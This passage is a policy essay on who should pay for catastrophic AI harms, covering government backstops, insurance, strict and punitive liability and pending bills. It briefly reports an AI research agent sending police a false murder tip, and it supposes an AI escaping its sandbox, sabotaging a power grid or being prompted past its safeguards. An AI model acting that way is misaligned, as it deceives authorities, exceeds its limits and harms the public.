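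A person who believes a covered vaccine injured them must first file a claim against the government in a special federal court. They do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If their injury appears in an official table and began within the period the table gives, the court presumes the vaccine caused it. The fund pays medical costs, lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. A claimant can reject the result and sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that they cannot argue in such a suit that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

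The terrorism program leaves victims' legal rights mostly alone and collects its money after an attack. The vaccine fund gives people an easier route to compensation but takes away much of their right to sue. It also gives manufacturers almost no financial reason to be careful, because the tax is the same for a very safe vaccine and a less safe one. To ensure safety, the country relies on the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a vaccine before a manufacturer can sell it.

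A similar levy on the use of AI models could pay for many modest injuries. It would need an equivalent of the injury table, though, and doctors know much more about vaccine injuries than anyone knows about how AI systems might cause harm. The vaccine fund is also far too small to serve as a model for catastrophes. It has paid a little over $5 billion since 1988, a tenth of the blackout loss.

### Proposals for AI

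CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to design a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses now and introduce it in stages. It prefers the nuclear industry's layered insurance to the terrorism insurance program as a model because the government would pay only after the industry's own money ran out. For possible amounts, CSIS cites a July 2026 report by the AI insurer AIUC and others, which suggests about $500 million of private insurance followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool held $20 billion, five developers would owe $4 billion each after the blackout, and the government would pay $29.5 billion.

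Before Congress created a backstop, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would set up a database of AI incidents. Companies could report ordinary failures voluntarily and in confidence, as pilots report near misses, but would have to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. State insurance commissioners would also map which AI losses existing policies still cover and give insurers a deadline to state their positions. Without this information, Congress would have to guess how large the backstop should be, or whether the country needs one.

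Congress would also have to specify in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the total loss must be and which official certifies it. To show the danger of vague wording, CSIS cites the drug company Merck, which lost about $1.4 billion in a 2017 cyberattack. Its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which their policies excluded, and the dispute lasted until a settlement in January 2024.

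Under this plan, private parties would pay premiums for the lowest layer and contribute to the pool after a loss. The recommendation names no price for the federal layer and no safety standard that a developer must meet to benefit from it. Premiums in the private layer could still vary with safety, because CSIS also wants governments to license independent organizations that would verify AI systems and give insurers something to rely on. (Fathom, the nonprofit that developed that idea, sponsored the research.)

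CSIS argues that the backstop will cost nothing if private insurers can cope by themselves, because it will never pay out. But a free guarantee against a 1 percent annual chance of paying $28 billion is worth $280 million a year to whoever receives it, even in years when nothing happens. It can also change how carefully a company behaves before anyone makes a claim.

Renee Henson, a legal scholar, puts more weight on price. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* combines a scheme like Price-Anderson, which covers nuclear power, with a pricing model and oversight. Its scope includes a wider range of technologies, such as autonomous vehicles and hospital risk-management tools. The scheme would charge the companies that create the risk and subject them to oversight in return for public cover.

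Henson starts from the premise that the usual methods of pricing risk don't work for AI harms, which raises the question of how a government could price them better than an insurer. A government can order a developer to hand over test results, and it can survive a mistake that would bankrupt an insurer, but its customers can lobby it. The federal flood insurance program charged many homeowners less than their risk justified for decades, and in 2017 Congress canceled $16 billion of the program's debt.

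China's stated aim for public support, by contrast, is to speed up the adoption of priority technologies, including AI. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines for insuring these technologies, with a national system of risk reserves and three regions as the first pilot zones. A government that wants companies to adopt AI faster has little reason to charge them the full price of the risk.

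### Free guarantees and priced ones

The usual objection to a backstop is moral hazard. The AIUC report warns that the terrorism program works as a subsidy in practice and cites evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. The problem would probably be worse with AI. The owner of an office tower can install barriers but has little influence over whether terrorists attack, while a developer decides what to build, how thoroughly to test it and when to release it.

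How much a free guarantee weakens the incentive depends on its design. Take again the $100 million measure against the blackout, which is worth $250 million to the public, and suppose it cuts the annual chance of a blackout from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Under the layered backstop, private parties would bear $22 billion of the loss, so the measure would save them an expected $110 million, just enough reason to pay for it. If the state covered all of the loss above $15 billion instead of 80 percent of it, the saving would fall to $75 million and they would not pay. If the measure cost $200 million, they would not pay for it even under the layered backstop, although the public would still gain from it.

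A state premium protects taxpayers if it is high enough, but it encourages care only if it varies with the risk. Suppose the state charges a premium equal to its expected cost, which is 1 percent of $28 billion, or $280 million a year. If the premium is the same whatever the developer does, taxpayers no longer subsidize the developer, but the developer still saves only $110 million by taking the measure. If the premium falls to $140 million once the developer takes the measure, the developer saves $250 million in total, which equals the measure's value to the public.

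Even an accurate premium of this kind would do little to reduce the risk of the epidemic. The private parties and the state together would pay at most $100 billion, which is no more than the developer alone could lose without a backstop. The developer would therefore still turn down the $5 billion program that halves the chance of an epidemic.

Gabriel Weil and others would address this gap with larger damages. Trout's 2024 paper on uninsurable AI risks instead proposes a fee that the developer would pay the government in advance, based on the expected harm from its systems, including harm that no company could pay for afterward. A 1 percent annual chance of a $2 trillion epidemic would mean a fee of $20 billion a year. The $5 billion program would cut that fee by $10 billion, so the developer would adopt it. Because the developer pays while still solvent, the fee can influence decisions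 that the threat of a lawsuit cannot.

Estimating the risk is difficult. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and reward answers in a way that encourages honesty. But if half of them put the chance of the epidemic at 1 percent and half at 0.1 percent, the fee could be anywhere from $2 billion to $20 billion, and the developer would have much to gain by arguing for the lower figure. A $20 billion fee might also persuade it to withdraw the model, which would be the right outcome if the danger outweighed the model's value to the world. If the experts had overestimated the danger, the withdrawal would be a loss.

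### What OpenAI's executives said in November 2025

The word "backstop" became notorious in AI policy through a dispute over financing for computer chips rather than liability for catastrophe. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help it pay for chips. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'* quotes her as describing "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen," which would make borrowing cheaper and let the company borrow more. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied, "Exactly."

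Friar withdrew the remark the same day, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments. She said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" that government and industry both had a role in building industrial capacity.

Friar was talking about a loan guarantee. Suppose the example developer borrows $50 billion for chips, loses its customers to a rival and cannot repay. With a federal guarantee, taxpayers would repay the lenders, even though no AI system had hurt anyone. An accident backstop would pay people harmed by an AI system, not the lenders.

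In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), a Conversations with Tyler transcript, the economist Tyler Cowen asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how AI companies would insure themselves, given that the federal government insures nuclear plants. (Under Price-Anderson, it mostly does not.) Altman replied that AI's economic impact would be so large that "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort," though he did not expect it to write policies. When Cowen said he feared the government would become the insurer of first resort, Altman said he did not want that either, and he later added, "I don't want them writing our insurance policies."

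Altman had made these remarks on October 17, almost three weeks before Friar's interview, but the podcast came out on the same day as the interview, and many readers treated the two as connected. His comparison of AI with past financial crises contributed to the confusion, because in those crises governments rescued companies and their creditors, not only people the companies had harmed.

The next day he separated the two subjects. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* quotes his statement that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centers, and that it had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories. He wrote that if OpenAI failed as a business, it should be allowed to fail. CIOL's *Let the market decide* reports that he distinguished this from a catastrophe that only a government could handle, such as an AI-driven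 cyberattack on a whole nation. He therefore kept his prediction about who would end up paying for a catastrophe, but he had not asked for a law to require it.

OpenAI had nevertheless asked for public help with its industry's expansion. In an October 27 letter to the White House, it proposed grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers and asked the government to extend a tax credit to AI data centers. The Blaze's *Trump tech czar slams OpenAI scheme for federal 'backstop' on spending* reproduces the passage on manufacturers. The letter is consistent with Altman's narrow denial because a tax credit is not a guarantee, but both can move costs from a company to taxpayers.

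The White House rejected the idea within two days. David Sacks, then its AI czar, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI and that if one of the country's at least five frontier companies failed, others would take its place. Officials told Bloomberg that a financial backstop was not under consideration (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). These refusals concerned financing and did not address what the government would do for the victims of an accident.

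### Would the state pay anyway?

A government can end up guaranteeing a company without promising to. If lenders believe it would rescue a failing developer, they will lend at lower interest rates and worry less about the developer's risks. In a November 2025 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the government would have to step in. She cited the company's debts, its complicated deals with suppliers and its requests for support, which fit that explanation but also fit a company that wanted to grow quickly.

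The journalist Reed Albergotti disagreed in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (2025), arguing that technology companies are not like banks and that Silicon Valley expects many of them to fail. This is a good answer to the fear of a commercial bailout, especially while several developers sell similar models. It does not help much with a catastrophe, because a company that replaces a bankrupt developer's product will not compensate that developer's victims.

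Governments often pay in such cases. Eleven days after the September 11, 2001, attacks, the United States created a fund that paid about $7 billion to injured people and families of the dead who gave up most of their rights to sue. Japan supported the Fukushima operator so it could keep paying claims. Defenders of a backstop can therefore argue that the public already carries the risk, and that a law would only make the arrangement orderly.

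The argument is sound but limited, but it supports charging developers for the guarantee. If taxpayers will pay after a disaster, they have a strong claim to collect fees from developers and inspect them beforehand, which is impossible when the rescue is improvised. The argument also does not justify starting public payments at $15 billion when the developer could pay $100 billion. The government can compensate victims and still let the developer's shareholders lose everything first. As long as shareholders expect that, the promise to compensate victims does not make the developer less careful.

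The state might not pay in full either. The federal government collected about $5 trillion in revenue in 2025, so compensating every victim of the epidemic would take about 40 percent of a year's revenue, while the epidemic was reducing tax receipts. The government could borrow the money, as it did during the coronavirus pandemic. But it spent most of what it borrowed then on supporting households and businesses, and never tried to compensate each family for its losses.

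## Strict and punitive liability

Some legislators and scholars worry that a developer would owe too little after a catastrophe, whereas people who propose caps, safe harbors and backstops worry that it could owe too much. The first group thinks that many victims would lose in court under existing law, and that a company with $100 billion could not pay $2 trillion in damages. Most of them would make developers liable without proof of carelessness. The law professor Gabriel Weil would go further and make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, through very large damages awards after smaller accidents.

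### What a court would do now

Victims of the blackout could already sue for negligence. They would have to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken, and show that it would have prevented the blackout. This is harder with an AI model than with a faulty valve, because engineers often cannot say which decision in training produced a particular behavior. A court can order a developer to hand over documents and make its engineers testify. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, therefore overstates the difficulty when it calls proving negligence an "impossible burden" if the evidence sits inside a few companies' labs. But getting that evidence can take years, and a judge may dismiss a complaint that lacks detail before the developer has to hand over anything.

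Some victims would lose a negligence suit even with all the evidence, because the developer had been careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if AI agents remain dangerous to third parties despite reasonable care.

Two other rules would narrow the claims. Most American courts do not let a business recover lost income in a negligence case unless it also suffered injury or property damage. New York's highest court applied this rule in 2001 against shops that had lost customers when a building collapse closed the streets around them. Much of the $50 billion blackout loss would be lost income of this kind, so a real developer might owe far less than the full amount. In the epidemic, the developer would argue that the person who released the virus was responsible. The Institute for Law & AI told senators that existing law would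 do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI. Still, a developer that had tested its model for this misuse would struggle to argue that the crime was unforeseeable.

Product liability requires a defect, though not always proof of carelessness. To prove a design defect, victims in many states must show that a safer alternative was feasible, which brings back much of the difficulty of proving negligence. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a federal court let a mother sue over a chatbot that she said had contributed to her son's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court thought the app could be a product because her claims concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. This early ruling concerned an app the victim had used, and a court might treat a general model differently if it harmed a stranger.

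### Abnormally dangerous activities

In the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke through into a neighbor's coal mine. The court held the owner liable without proof of carelessness, because anyone who keeps something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" is responsible for the damage. *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), an article in The Conversation by the business law professor Deven Desai, suggests that a lawyer could use the same principle against a developer that lost control of an AI system it had meant to keep in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

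The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* sets out the modern American rule, which has two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

The condition about reasonable care would put a developer in an awkward position. If it argued that a careful company could control the danger, it would imply that a company whose model caused a catastrophe was careless. If it argued that no company could, it would concede the victims' point. Its best answer would be that the risk left after reasonable care is real but small. The Conversation expects the warnings in Anthropic's share filing to make that answer less convincing.

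The common usage test is the larger obstacle. Cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, but courts apply negligence to driving because nearly everyone does it. Whether frontier AI is in common usage depends on how a court describes the activity, since many people use AI models but only a few companies train the most capable ones. The Conversation says lawyers could make a strong case against rogue AI that most people cannot obtain. A developer could reply that the *Restatement*'s commentary treats the transmission of electricity as common, although few companies do it, because power lines run through the whole community. A popular chatbot looks more like the power grid than like dynamite. The doctrine therefore fits an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory fairly well, but it fits the epidemic less well if the person who made the virus used a product with millions of other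 customers.

### When an agent does what would be a crime

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its research agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026). A person who knowingly sent such a tip would usually be committing a crime. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Weil warned the same month that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible.

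If an engineer at a power company wrongfully cut off a city's power in the course of the job, the company would owe damages even if it had hired and supervised the engineer carefully. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it commits no wrong that a court could attribute to the company. If an agent cut off the power instead, the victims would have to find a human who was careless, and there may be none if the developer and its customer both took reasonable care.

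Criminal law has a similar gap because the main American hacking statute requires proof of intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that legislators had written that standard for human offenders. Ohm has more confidence than Weil in ordinary civil suits. He called the common law "flexible and adaptable" but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

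### Weil's proposal

Weil makes the fullest case for more liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper starts from the premise that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. Ordinary damages cannot deter a developer from causing such disasters, so Weil proposes changing three parts of the law.

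Courts or legislatures would treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers strictly liable. Developers would have to carry liability insurance. A 2026 talk announcement from Harvard College describes a requirement that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Courts would also award punitive damages for harm that a developer had risked but could never pay for. Weil would allow these damages even without malice or recklessness, because a well-meaning developer can also create a risk of catastrophe.

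Suppose a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 million incident, such as the hospital loss, and a 0.01 percent chance of causing the $2 trillion epidemic.

1. The expected loss from the epidemic is 0.01 percent of $2 trillion, or $200 million.
2. The developer could pay only $100 billion after an epidemic, so the expected compensation is 0.01 percent of that, or $10 million.
3. The other $190 million is expected harm for which no court could collect.
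4. The smaller incident happens once in every 100 such releases. To collect an average of $190 million per release, a court would have to add 100 times that amount, or $19 billion, each time the smaller incident occurred.

The punitive award would be 38 times the hospital group's actual loss. It would also make the developer's expected liability match the expected harm.

| | Expected harm | Developer's expected bill without punitive damages | Developer's expected bill with punitive damages |
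|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million incident | $5 million | $5 million | $195 million |
| $2 trillion epidemic | $200 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | $205 million | $15 million | $205 million |

Now suppose an $80 million safety program would halve both risks. It would prevent $102.5 million of expected harm, so it would be worth its cost. Without punitive damages, the program would save the developer only $7.5 million, and the developer would turn it down. With them, it would save the full $102.5 million. A company that can pay $100 billion could pay a $19.5 billion award in full, so the whole award gives it a reason to reduce the risk. Most of a $2 trillion judgment would give it no added reason, because the company could not pay it.

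### Warning shots and their limits

The method can go wrong if the two risks have different causes. Suppose a software patch would prevent the hospital incident but do nothing about the epidemic. The patch would prevent only $5 million of expected harm but save the developer $195 million in expected damages, so the developer would be eager to buy it. Without the hospital incident, a court would have no occasion to make the developer pay for the epidemic risk.

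Weil acknowledged this problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online summary of the proposal. Developers might have strong reasons to eliminate "warning shots," the smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger, without doing much about the danger itself. Weil's solution is to give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are connected, which economists call their elasticity. If a hacker corrupted the hospital's records by using prompts to bypass the same safeguards that prevent the model from helping someone make a virus, the award should be large, because whatever makes one accident less likely probably does the same for the other. If the cause was an ordinary bug in the software that connected the model to the hospital's database, there should be little or no award.

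Warning shots also have to be common enough to keep the award within what the developer can pay. If the hospital incident had a 0.1 percent chance of happening instead of 1 percent, the award would have to be $190 billion, nearly twice what the developer could pay. In this example, the method works fully only if the chance of the smaller incident is at least about 0.19 percent. If a danger produced no smaller incidents, there would be no award.

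The method works even less well for extinction. Suppose a court valued each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, less than a tenth of the figure that American transport regulators use. The loss would be $8 quadrillion. If the release had a one in a million chance of causing extinction, the expected harm from extinction alone would be $8 billion, and the award after the hospital incident would have to rise by $800 billion. The developer in the example could pay the full award only if the chance was below about one in 10 million. A smaller award would still give it some reason to reduce the risk, which ordinary damages cannot do.

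All these figures depend on a jury being able to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the jury put the epidemic's probability at 0.1 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the award would be $190 billion. At 0.001 percent, it would be $1.9 billion. Trout's fee for uninsurable risks needs the same estimate, but experts could make it calmly before release, while a jury would make it when hearing the case of a ruined hospital group.

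Compulsory insurance would help with some of this, because an insurer would estimate the risk in advance and charge for it. But California and New York do not let insurers pay most punitive awards, on the theory that wrongdoers should bear the punishment themselves. A legislature would have to change that rule for insurers to price catastrophic risk the way Weil proposes. The $19.5 billion bill would also use up nearly all of the $20 billion that Trout considers the most cover any company has assembled.

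### The Supreme Court's limit on punitive damages

The US Constitution restricts awards of this kind. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), State Farm had refused to settle claims over a fatal car accident for the amount of the at-fault driver's policy, which exposed the driver to a much larger judgment. A jury later punished the company for this, and the Utah Supreme Court upheld $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The US Supreme Court threw out the award. It declined to set a fixed limit, but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process, and that the limit might be one to one where compensation is substantial.

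At a nine-to-one ratio, the punitive award for the hospital incident would be $4.5 billion. The incident has a 1 percent chance of happening, so the award would add $45 million to the developer's expected bill, less than a quarter of the $190 million that Weil's method requires. At one to one, it would add $5 million. The lower ratio is a realistic possibility. In 2008, the Supreme Court applied it to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which had led to about $507 million in compensation, and cut the punitive award from $2.5 billion. That decision rested on judge-made maritime law, not the Constitution, so Congress could change the rule for similar cases.

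Weil's proposal has a second constitutional problem, which may be harder to solve. The Supreme Court has allowed courts to consider the harm a defendant's conduct might have caused as well as the harm it did cause. In 1993 it upheld a $10 million punitive award where actual damages were $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a case about a smoker's death, the Court said that the relevant potential harm is harm to the plaintiff, and that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Nearly all of the $19 billion would be for an epidemic that might have killed people with no connection to the hospital group.

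A statute cannot repeal a constitutional limit, but it could make the proposal much easier to defend. State legislatures could allow punitive damages without proof of malice or recklessness. They could also publish the formula in advance, which would address the Court's complaint that defendants had no fair notice of how severely a jury might punish them. Courts have tolerated high ratios when a legislature chose the amount. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a statutory award of $75, more than 100 times the loss, to a passenger whom a railroad had overcharged by 66 cents.

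A legislature could avoid the ratio by making the $19 billion a civil penalty owed to the state. Judges would then ask whether the penalty was grossly out of proportion to the offense, and the state could argue that the offense was endangering the whole public. Paying the state would also prevent one hospital group from collecting $19 billion for a danger that everyone had shared. A developer that had taken reasonable care would object that it had committed no offense, and nobody knows how the current Court would respond. Weil calls the reforms proposed in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* "much more controversial" than the paper's account of existing law.

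### The bills compared

None of the main bills adopts Weil's whole proposal. The closest on strict liability is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for state legislatures that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. It declares the development, training and release of frontier AI to be abnormally dangerous, so a court would not have to decide whether those activities were in common usage.

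The model bill applies to catastrophic harm, which means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The totals count harm from a single developer's models, either in one event or over 12 months. Illinois's SB 3444 set almost the same threshold, but at $1 billion in damage it would have removed a developer's liability for negligence, whereas the model bill would impose strict liability.

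Anyone who suffered such harm, or the state attorney general, could sue the frontier developers whose work contributed to the model's dangerous capabilities or its release, including the developer of an underlying model that another company had modified. Each developer would owe the whole amount and could then seek a share from the others. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The power company that deployed the grid agent would owe nothing under the bill, but victims could still sue it for negligence, which Trout's exclusive liability would not allow. The bill also cancels contracts that make customers pay a developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute says developers use such contracts to shift responsibility onto small companies that cannot test or fix the model.

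Under the bill, the example developer would be strictly liable for the blackout whether its agent had made an innocent mistake or sabotaged the grid. It would also be strictly liable for the epidemic, but victims would still collect only $100 billion of the $2 trillion, because the bill requires no insurance and creates no punitive damages. The bill would probably not cover the hospital loss unless a court counted the hospital group as critical infrastructure or enough patients died. It therefore leaves out the smaller accidents on which Weil's method depends, although victims could still sue for negligence.

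Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act in October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft would therefore close the gap that Weil described, at least for victims who can show that an agent caused their loss.

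Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a narrower bill about hacking by AI agents. Roll Call reports that it would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also confirm that criminal penalties for hacking apply to a company or user that deploys an agent to commit crimes. Stanciuc instead describes the civil standard as a failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. If recklessness is the standard, plaintiffs would have to prove more than in an ordinary negligence suit, and the bill's main contribution would be to federal hacking law.

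The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would instead classify AI systems as products under federal law. Individuals and state attorneys general could sue developers over defective design, missing warnings, broken warranties or an unreasonably dangerous product. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a company that deployed the system could be liable for modifying or misusing it, but could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, courts could sometimes infer a defect from the circumstances, and the act would displace state law only where the two conflict. The Future of Life Institute's second model bill for states, Tsalidis's *Frontier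 AI Product Liability Act* (2026), takes a similar approach and lists factors for deciding whether a frontier model is defective.

The European Union has already passed a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but they do not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The developer can rebut the presumption. In most member countries, it can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could be a powerful defense for a company developing frontier AI.

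Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A hospital group could not use it to recover the $500 million, although injured patients could sue. It would also not cover most of the blackout loss. The old directive let member countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical defective products, at no less than €70 million, but the new one does not.

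| Proposal | Who may sue | For what harm | Against whom | Fault and defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model bill | Victims; state attorney general | Catastrophic harm | Frontier developers | No fault or defect needed; autonomy is no defense |
| CLAIM Act draft | Victims, including third parties | Harm by AI agents | Developers | Reasonable care is no defense |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Civil plaintiffs; prosecutors | Hacking by AI agents | Developers and users | Recklessness, by most accounts |
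| AI LEAD Act | Individuals; attorneys general | Harm from AI products | Developers; sometimes deployers | Depends on the claim; usually a defect |
| EU directive | Individuals | Death, injury, private property or data | Manufacturers; sometimes importers and others | Defect needed; undiscoverable defects usually excused |

### Would full liability deter too much?

Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm its model does but does not receive all the benefit. Customers often value a product at more than its price, and competitors learn from it for free. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations. Suppose releasing a new model would earn its developer $150 million, bring other people $1 billion in benefits, and cause $205 million in expected harm. Society's expected gain would be $945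 million, but under Weil's rule the developer would expect to lose $55 million, so it would not release the model.

This is a serious objection, and it applies to strict liability even without punitive damages. But it is a weaker argument for limiting liability than it first appears, because a limit is worth more to the developer of a more dangerous model. Suppose a second model had the same $1 billion in benefits but only $20 million in expected harm. Excusing both developers from all damages would give the developer of the more dangerous model a subsidy ten times as large. A government that wants more of AI's benefits could fund research grants or buy AI services for schools and hospitals, and still make developers pay for their accidents.

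Supporters of negligence can reply that governments are unlikely to set such a subsidy accurately. A negligence rule partly serves the same purpose, because a developer that takes reasonable care does not have to pay for the remaining risk. The developer then has less reason to abandon a useful model and still has a reason to test it. This is probably the best argument against strict liability, but it depends on courts noticing which precautions a developer skipped, which critics of negligence say courts cannot do. A developer's profit from a release can also exceed the public benefit. If a company hurries a model out to take customers from a rival, it profits, but the public may get little that it would not have had a few weeks later.

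### Small rivals and open models

Large developers might welcome a strict rule that smaller rivals could not afford, especially if the law required insurance. The model bill partly addresses this by applying only to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run, which would exclude most start-ups. But a developer that reached the same capabilities with less computing would also be excluded. Without compulsory insurance, the rule could instead favor smaller developers. A company worth $1 billion could lose at most $1 billion after the blackout, so it would have much less reason to be careful than the example developer. Exempting it because it was small would reduce that incentive further.

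Kahn also warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for a customer's mistakes may provide the medical or financial service itself, where it can control how people use the model. That might reduce accidents, but it would leave fewer independent companies.

Open models are the harder case because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can run a copy. The developer cannot recall those copies, watch how people use them or stop someone from stripping out the safeguards. The model bill would make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any copy or modified version within five years of release. The argument about uncaptured benefits is especially strong for open models, because the developer gives them away. But losing control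 of a dangerous model makes it more dangerous, and a rule that ignored this would favor the riskier way of releasing it. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software only if the developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. American liability might have little effect on a foreign developer with no assets in the United States, in which case it would burden American open models without removing foreign ones.

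### Proving the cause

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove fault, but they still have to show that the model caused their loss. In the blackout, there would probably be records of which agent sent which command. Causation would be much harder to prove in the epidemic, since the person who made the virus might have succeeded without AI. American courts usually require victims to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Victims would therefore get full compensation if the evidence showed a 60 percent chance that the model had made the difference, but nothing if it showed a 40 percent chance.

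Lawmakers have several ways to make this less arbitrary. They could require developers to keep records of dangerous conversations, and let courts draw conclusions against a company that destroyed its records. They could make compensation proportional to the probability that the model caused the harm, so that a 40 percent chance led to 40 percent of the damages. California's highest court did something similar in 1980 for women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The women could not tell which company had made the drug, so the court let them recover from manufacturers according to each one's share of the market. Weil would also relax the doctrine of proximate cause, which excludes harms that a court considers too remote or unforeseeable. None of this would help much with an open model that someone had run on their own computer.

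### Deterrence before the harm

Strict liability alone would do little to prevent the epidemic. Weil accepts this, and in Noema calls direct liability an "ineffective mechanism for regulating uninsurable risks." Weil relies instead on punitive damages, which charge the developer while it is still solvent. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer has no reason to prefer a release risking $1 trillion over one risking $5 trillion. Punitive damages could give it a reason, because a smaller accident would bring a much larger award for the more dangerous release. But a start-up worth $1 billion could not pay a $19 billion award either. For such a company, Weil's punitive damages would work only with compulsory insurance.

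Critics also say that lawsuits come too late, after people have died. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the standard reply that the prospect of paying damages encourages a company to look for dangers before it releases a model. Insurance strengthens this effect because the company must pay the premium right away. But deterrence depends on executives taking a distant and improbable lawsuit seriously, and a company racing its rivals may care more about the next six months. It also depends on their believing the risk is real, because an executive who is sure that a model is safe will expect to pay no damages under any liability rule.

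Three scholars, including Ramakrishnan, have therefore argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until Congress creates proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because liability addresses what Weil considers the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows more about its model than a regulator does. This is an advantage for the hospital loss and the blackout, where the developer could pay damages and would want the cheapest way to avoid them. But if an epidemic could come without a smaller accident first, an agency with the power to stop the release would offer protection that damages awarded afterward could not.

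## Nonreciprocal risk, and whether a limit can be fair

Weil would put liability at the center of AI governance because developers impose risks on other people. But nearly everyone imposes risks on others, for example by driving, keeping a dog or going to work with a cold. The charge that these proposals amount to an admission therefore depends on a further claim, that the public does not expose developers to comparable risks. The legal scholar George Fletcher explained why that difference might matter.

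### Fletcher's theory of reciprocity

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that victims have a right to compensation for injuries from nonreciprocal risks. He defined these as risks "greater in degree and different in order" from those the victim imposes on the defendant. A pilot endangers the people under the flight path, who do nothing to endanger the airplane. If the airplane crashes into a house, the homeowner should receive compensation even if the pilot flew carefully. Two pilots flying near each other impose roughly equal risks of collision, so neither owes the other compensation unless one was negligent.

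Drivers are in the same position as the two pilots. Each endangers the others about as much as they endanger him, and Fletcher thought they should all accept the ordinary accidents that result. A driver who speeds imposes more than his fair share of risk and has to pay for the harm. Fletcher could therefore explain negligence and strict liability by a single principle. Courts compare the risk a careless driver creates with the risk other drivers create, and they compare the risk from someone who uses dynamite with the risks people in the whole community create.

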